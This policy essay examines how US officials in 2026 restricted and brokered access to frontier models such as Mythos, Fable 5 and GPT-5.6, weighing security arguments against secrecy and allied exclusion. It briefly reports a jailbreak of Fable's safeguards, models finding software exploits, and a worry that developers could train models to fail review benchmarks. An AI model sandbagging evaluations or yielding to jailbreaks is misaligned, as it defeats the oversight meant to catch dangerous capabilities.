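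American tax law forbids the president and his staff from asking any IRS employee to audit a particular taxpayer, and an employee who gets such a request must report it. If AI selects the audits, an official could type the name into the system without asking an employee. The ban might well not apply then, and there would be no employee to report the request. Congress could extend the ban to instructions given to AI systems and require the software to report them automatically to an outside body.

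Forethought accepts that rules like these could slow the government's adoption of AI, and considers this a real drawback when foreign rivals are adopting it too. Logging should be a minor burden, but a model that often refuses lawful orders could seriously hamper the government. Lawmakers could therefore start with logs, outside audits and a ban on partisan targeting, and test refusals more carefully before relying on them in combat.

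Congress has a regular opportunity to act because it passes bills on defence and intelligence every year. If one of those bills guaranteed access to frontier models, it could make that right conditional on safeguards, so that an agency that stopped keeping logs or refused to show them to auditors would lose its right to the next model. A court would have to decide whether an agency had broken the conditions, since neither the agency nor the developer could be trusted to judge its own case.

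## Does access turn into control over who may use a model?

A government that gets a powerful model before anyone else may also want to decide who gets it next. In 2026, American officials had early access and also controlled who got access next. If their early access led to that control, guaranteeing access could lead to more control.

### Who declares a threat, and to whom

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority, usually a political leader, tells an audience that something it values will not survive unless the state acts at once. The three scholars call the speaker the securitizing actor and the thing in danger the referent object. If the audience accepts the claim, the state can break rules that normally bind it, for example by acting in secret or without a vote. If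 the audience rejects the claim, the speaker has only attempted to securitize the issue.

The theory leaves open whether the threat is real. A government can securitize a genuine danger, and sometimes should. But Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred that governments handle problems through ordinary politics, because declaring an emergency cuts debate short.

RUSI applied the idea to frontier AI after the June order against Anthropic. It accepts that these models deserve some attention from security officials, but objects that a few people now decide who may use them, on terms that nobody else can see.

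A developer was arguably the first person to raise the alarm in 2026. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast quoted by O'Brien that Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks thought there was some truth in the warning. Amodei gave it to a small group of officials, who then took the exceptional measures themselves. The public and Congress, whose consent would matter most in a democracy, mostly heard about those measures afterwards.

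### Orders and requests

Only one of the main restrictions in 2026 was a legal order. Officials brought about the others by making requests, raising objections, or helping to choose a developer's partners.

| Date | What officials did | Order or request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | Opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more companies | Objection, with no reported order | Anthropic announced wider access on 2 June |
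| 12 June | Barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence | Order | Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone |
| By 25 June | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 | Request | About 20 customers had access until 9 July |
| 26 June | Let selected American institutions use Mythos 5 | Partial lifting of the order | Fable 5 stayed offline |
| 30 June | Withdrew the remaining controls | End of the order | Fable 5 returned worldwide |
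| July | Reportedly began approving partners for early access | Disputed | The list and criteria remained secret |
| September | Asked that US agencies test new models before UK AISI | Request | Anthropic appears to have complied; officials reportedly dropped the request by 11 October |

In his June letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). His authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

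In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model without some of those safeguards. In the version of the jailbreak that Anthropic reviewed, the user essentially asked Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Fable found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. Lutnick's letter gave no details, so outsiders could not weigh the government's evidence.

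Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which is understandable because officials could check a list of institutions but not the millions of people who might use Fable. Lutnick withdrew the rest of the controls on 30 June. His department can restrict access again when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

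Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

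Accounts differ on how much control officials had during this preview. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part. According to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026), the government approved access customer by customer. Being able to reject customers would give officials much more power than only being told who they are.

OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic's best models off the market, which would make any company hesitate. Axios' source said, however, that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before that happened, so fear of the same treatment is probably not the whole explanation.

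### The trusted-partner list

In July the dispute moved from single models to who picks the trusted partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners in Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a new federal cybersecurity programme. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* covers the same report more cautiously, describing a plan under which future releases could need approval.

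The White House replied that participation was voluntary. This does not really contradict CNBC's sources, because a company might be free to stay out of the programme but need the government's agreement for each partner once it joined. Executive Order 14409 allows something close to this, because it has officials help select partners but rules out mandatory preclearance of releases.

A place on the list is valuable because a bank with early access can repair its systems before its competitors can, and a security company can build products on a model that its rivals have not seen. The Information called membership "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Since the criteria are secret, a rejected applicant cannot tell whether officials turned it down for poor security or for its politics. There is no public evidence that officials have chosen partners for political reasons, but Representative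 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company", with no law or oversight.

### Britain's turn to wait

In September the restrictions extended to a friendly government's testers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, the first time the institute had missed the chance to test one of the company's models before release, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). At first this looked like the company's own decision.

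Later that month, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior US official said the policy of testing first had applied to every new frontier model. Yet UK AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the model launched in June, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or American agencies had tested Fable first.

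Officials then changed their minds. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The episode lasted only a few weeks and involved no known legal order.

### The case for a short delay

The best defence of these restrictions is that a model that finds software flaws helps attackers sooner than defenders. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as the model finds it, while a defender has to write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine. If a hospital needs ten days to do this and everyone gets the model on the same day, its systems could be exposed for those ten days. If the hospital gets the model two weeks early, it could finish four days before the public release.

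Officials had good reason to think GPT-5.6 Sol belonged in this category. UK AISI had already shown in April that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). OpenAI's own tests put Sol roughly level with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while using about a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete, working one by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was better at helping people repair software than at carrying out complete attacks.

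The general release came 13 days after the preview began, a modest burden on OpenAI if the preview protected important networks. But only 20 customers got the head start, and they could not have included many of the country's hospitals, banks and water companies. OpenAI complained that the process kept its best tools from cyber defenders as well as ordinary users. A large software supplier can protect many others by fixing its own product, so the preview's value depends heavily on who the 20 customers were, and OpenAI did not name them at the time.

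A delay also achieves less if attackers already have models that are just as good. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* cites two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. RUSI, more cautiously, thinks openly available models have sharply narrowed the gap but closed ones are still better at the hardest kinds of exploitation. If RUSI is right, a short delay still gives defenders some advantage over attackers who rely on open models.

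The defence is much weaker for Fable 5 and for Britain. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so anyone who wanted to misuse it had already had a chance, and the evidence for pulling it was in dispute. Withholding a model from UK AISI slightly reduces the risk of a leak, but it also keeps out a skilled team that could find weaknesses in the safeguards before criminals do.

### Rules that few people can read

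The August framework was supposed to replace these improvised decisions with a regular process. Nolan quotes two critics with quite different views who attacked it because the administration did not publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden.

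In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and did not think that secret, voluntary rules could regulate such an important technology. According to TechCentral.ie, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, another think tank, said that the United States still has no predictable process, set by statute, for judging whether a frontier model is secure.

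Smaller developers worry about losing customers. Only a handful of companies attended when officials explained the framework, according to one of Nolan's sources. Developers of open-weight models appear to be exempt from review, which saves them time. But their customers may come to prefer closed models that the government seems to have approved, and some of these developers don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. The large companies face the delays, so the framework could slow them down and still make it harder for anyone else to win their customers.

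There are reasonable arguments for keeping parts of the framework secret. Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder, told Axios that companies might "game" the benchmarks that decide whether a model needs review. If officials published the test questions, a developer could train its model to fail them and escape review. Hackers could also use a full list of trusted partners to choose targets. Neither risk justifies hiding the general definition of a covered model, the time limit for a review, the standards a partner must meet or the way to appeal.

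RUSI names fragmentation and capture among the consequences of handling access this way. It uses "fragmentation" to mean that each company and government sets its own levels of access, so even researchers with special permission may not know how their access compares with others'. Capture means that a government can shape what a company sells, because each company negotiates alone and has no common standard to point to. A company that the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk is especially likely to struggle to refuse its requests.

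Anthropic was in that position in September, when it was still fighting the Pentagon's designation in court. No public evidence shows that the case influenced its decision on Mythos 5.1, and it may simply have agreed with the officials. OpenAI complied with a similar request without such a dispute. Both companies also had an incentive to cooperate, since doing so early may make government contracts easier to win. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that voluntary schemes tend to become standards that everyone is expected to meet, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure.

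RUSI proposes agreeing and publishing criteria for access, based on the computer security principle that users get only the access they need and only for as long as they need it. It asks whether a cyber review takes thirty days or whether that was just "the period that proved negotiable". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. If officials had been required to give written reasons, meet a deadline and defend their decision in court, they could still have stopped Fable 5, but they would have needed better evidence than Anthropic says it was shown.

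### Which governments would hold a guarantee?

Most arguments for guaranteed parity concern a government and the companies under its laws. For the leading American developers, that is the US government. Other governments have similar reasons to want the models, since hackers attack their hospitals too, but they have much less power to get them.

Close allies have had intermittent access. Britain tested Mythos in April and Fable before its June launch, was left waiting in September, and had apparently regained access by October. The European Union did worse. On 1 July a European Commission spokesman said it was still hoping to get Mythos through Project Glasswing and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Anthropic had planned to add 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. It announced wider access on the day Trump signed the executive order, and the export controls followed ten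 days later. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only American organisations could use it, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to add international partners.

The difference arose partly because Britain and the EU wanted access for different purposes. UK AISI needs a model for a few weeks to test it, and its results are useful to the developer and to Washington. European organisations wanted to use Mythos to protect their own networks, which takes longer and involves many more people. Inspection access is therefore easier for an ally to obtain, but even that access was not secure.

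A contract with the developer would not solve the problem. Suppose the German government paid Anthropic for three years of guaranteed access, and in the second year the Commerce Department required a licence for every foreign user. Anthropic would have to obey American law, and a court would probably excuse it for breaking the contract. Germany would also need a promise from Washington, perhaps an agreement that exempts named agencies from export controls or at least gives them several months' notice. The United States could still break such an agreement, but that would harm its relations with Germany in a way that a quiet request to a company does not.

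Developers can offer something weaker. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. An AI developer could make the same promise, though the customer would be without the model during the case, and the developer might lose.

Governments with no special relationship with Washington can expect access only to models on public sale, and for 18 days in June they could not buy Fable 5. Some are preparing to manage without American models. RUSI lists regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, and notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models are weaker than American frontier models, but Washington cannot switch them off. RUSI calls this consequence "exclusion" and warns that it may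 give China influence that the United States could have had.

Allies are hedging too. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April that her country would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. A group of British companies has also announced plans for a national frontier model. Omran Sharaf, a senior official in the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should help design the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". None of these countries can yet replace what the American companies sell, so for most of them a firm arrangement with Washington would be worth more over the next few years than a model of their own.

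### Did access lead to control?

The timing suggests that inspecting models does not by itself lead governments to restrict them. CAISI has had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024, but the first known request to limit a launch in advance came almost two years later. Google also gave the government early access to a cyber model in July, and Forlini's account mentions no limit on which customers could use it. The obvious change between the 2024 agreements and the first request was Mythos, which convinced officials that a commercial model could threaten important networks.

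The events of April also suggest that officials wanted Mythos and wanted to keep it from others for the same reason, its ability to break into computers. On 17 April Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration wanted wider access to the model for itself. By the end of the month, officials were drafting guidance to get agencies around the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They were also opposing Anthropic's plan to increase the number of organisations with the model from about 50 to 120. The executive order, with its offer of early access, came more than a month later.

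The June order did not result from the government's access either. Anthropic says it had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with American officials, and they let the launch go ahead. They apparently changed their minds because someone later showed them a jailbreak.

Access did make control easier in other cases. OpenAI showed officials what GPT-5.6 could do before the launch, so they knew it was "Mythos-like" and could ask for limits before it was released. Without the preview, they would have had to act after the release, as they did with Fable, and that was far more disruptive. Whether easier control is an advantage or a danger depends on how good the officials' reasons are.

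Using a model can also give officials a motive to exclude others. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that some officials opposed the April expansion because they thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. The NSA was already using Mythos, and if chips were scarce, each new partner could have slowed the agency's service. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint". Even so, a right to unlimited use of a scarce model would give the state a lasting reason to limit the number of users. Reserving a fixed amount of capacity for agencies, as governments do with satellites, would largely remove that motive.

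The clearest link between access and control is a government's right to get a model first. If American agencies must have a model before UK AISI does, then UK AISI has to wait, even if no one intends the delay. The 30-day window in the executive order has the same effect. Parity doesn't require that priority, because a government can have the same access as a developer's staff while British testers and trusted partners have it too.

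On this evidence, fear of cyberattacks mostly explains both the government's demand for access and its restrictions on everyone else. Full parity might even weaken the case for delays. If agencies could use an internal model as soon as the developer's staff did, they would have months to secure their own systems before its release, and less reason to ask for two more weeks at the end. But they would also have months to object to the release, so a law guaranteeing access would need to state separately who may stop a launch, on what grounds and for how long.
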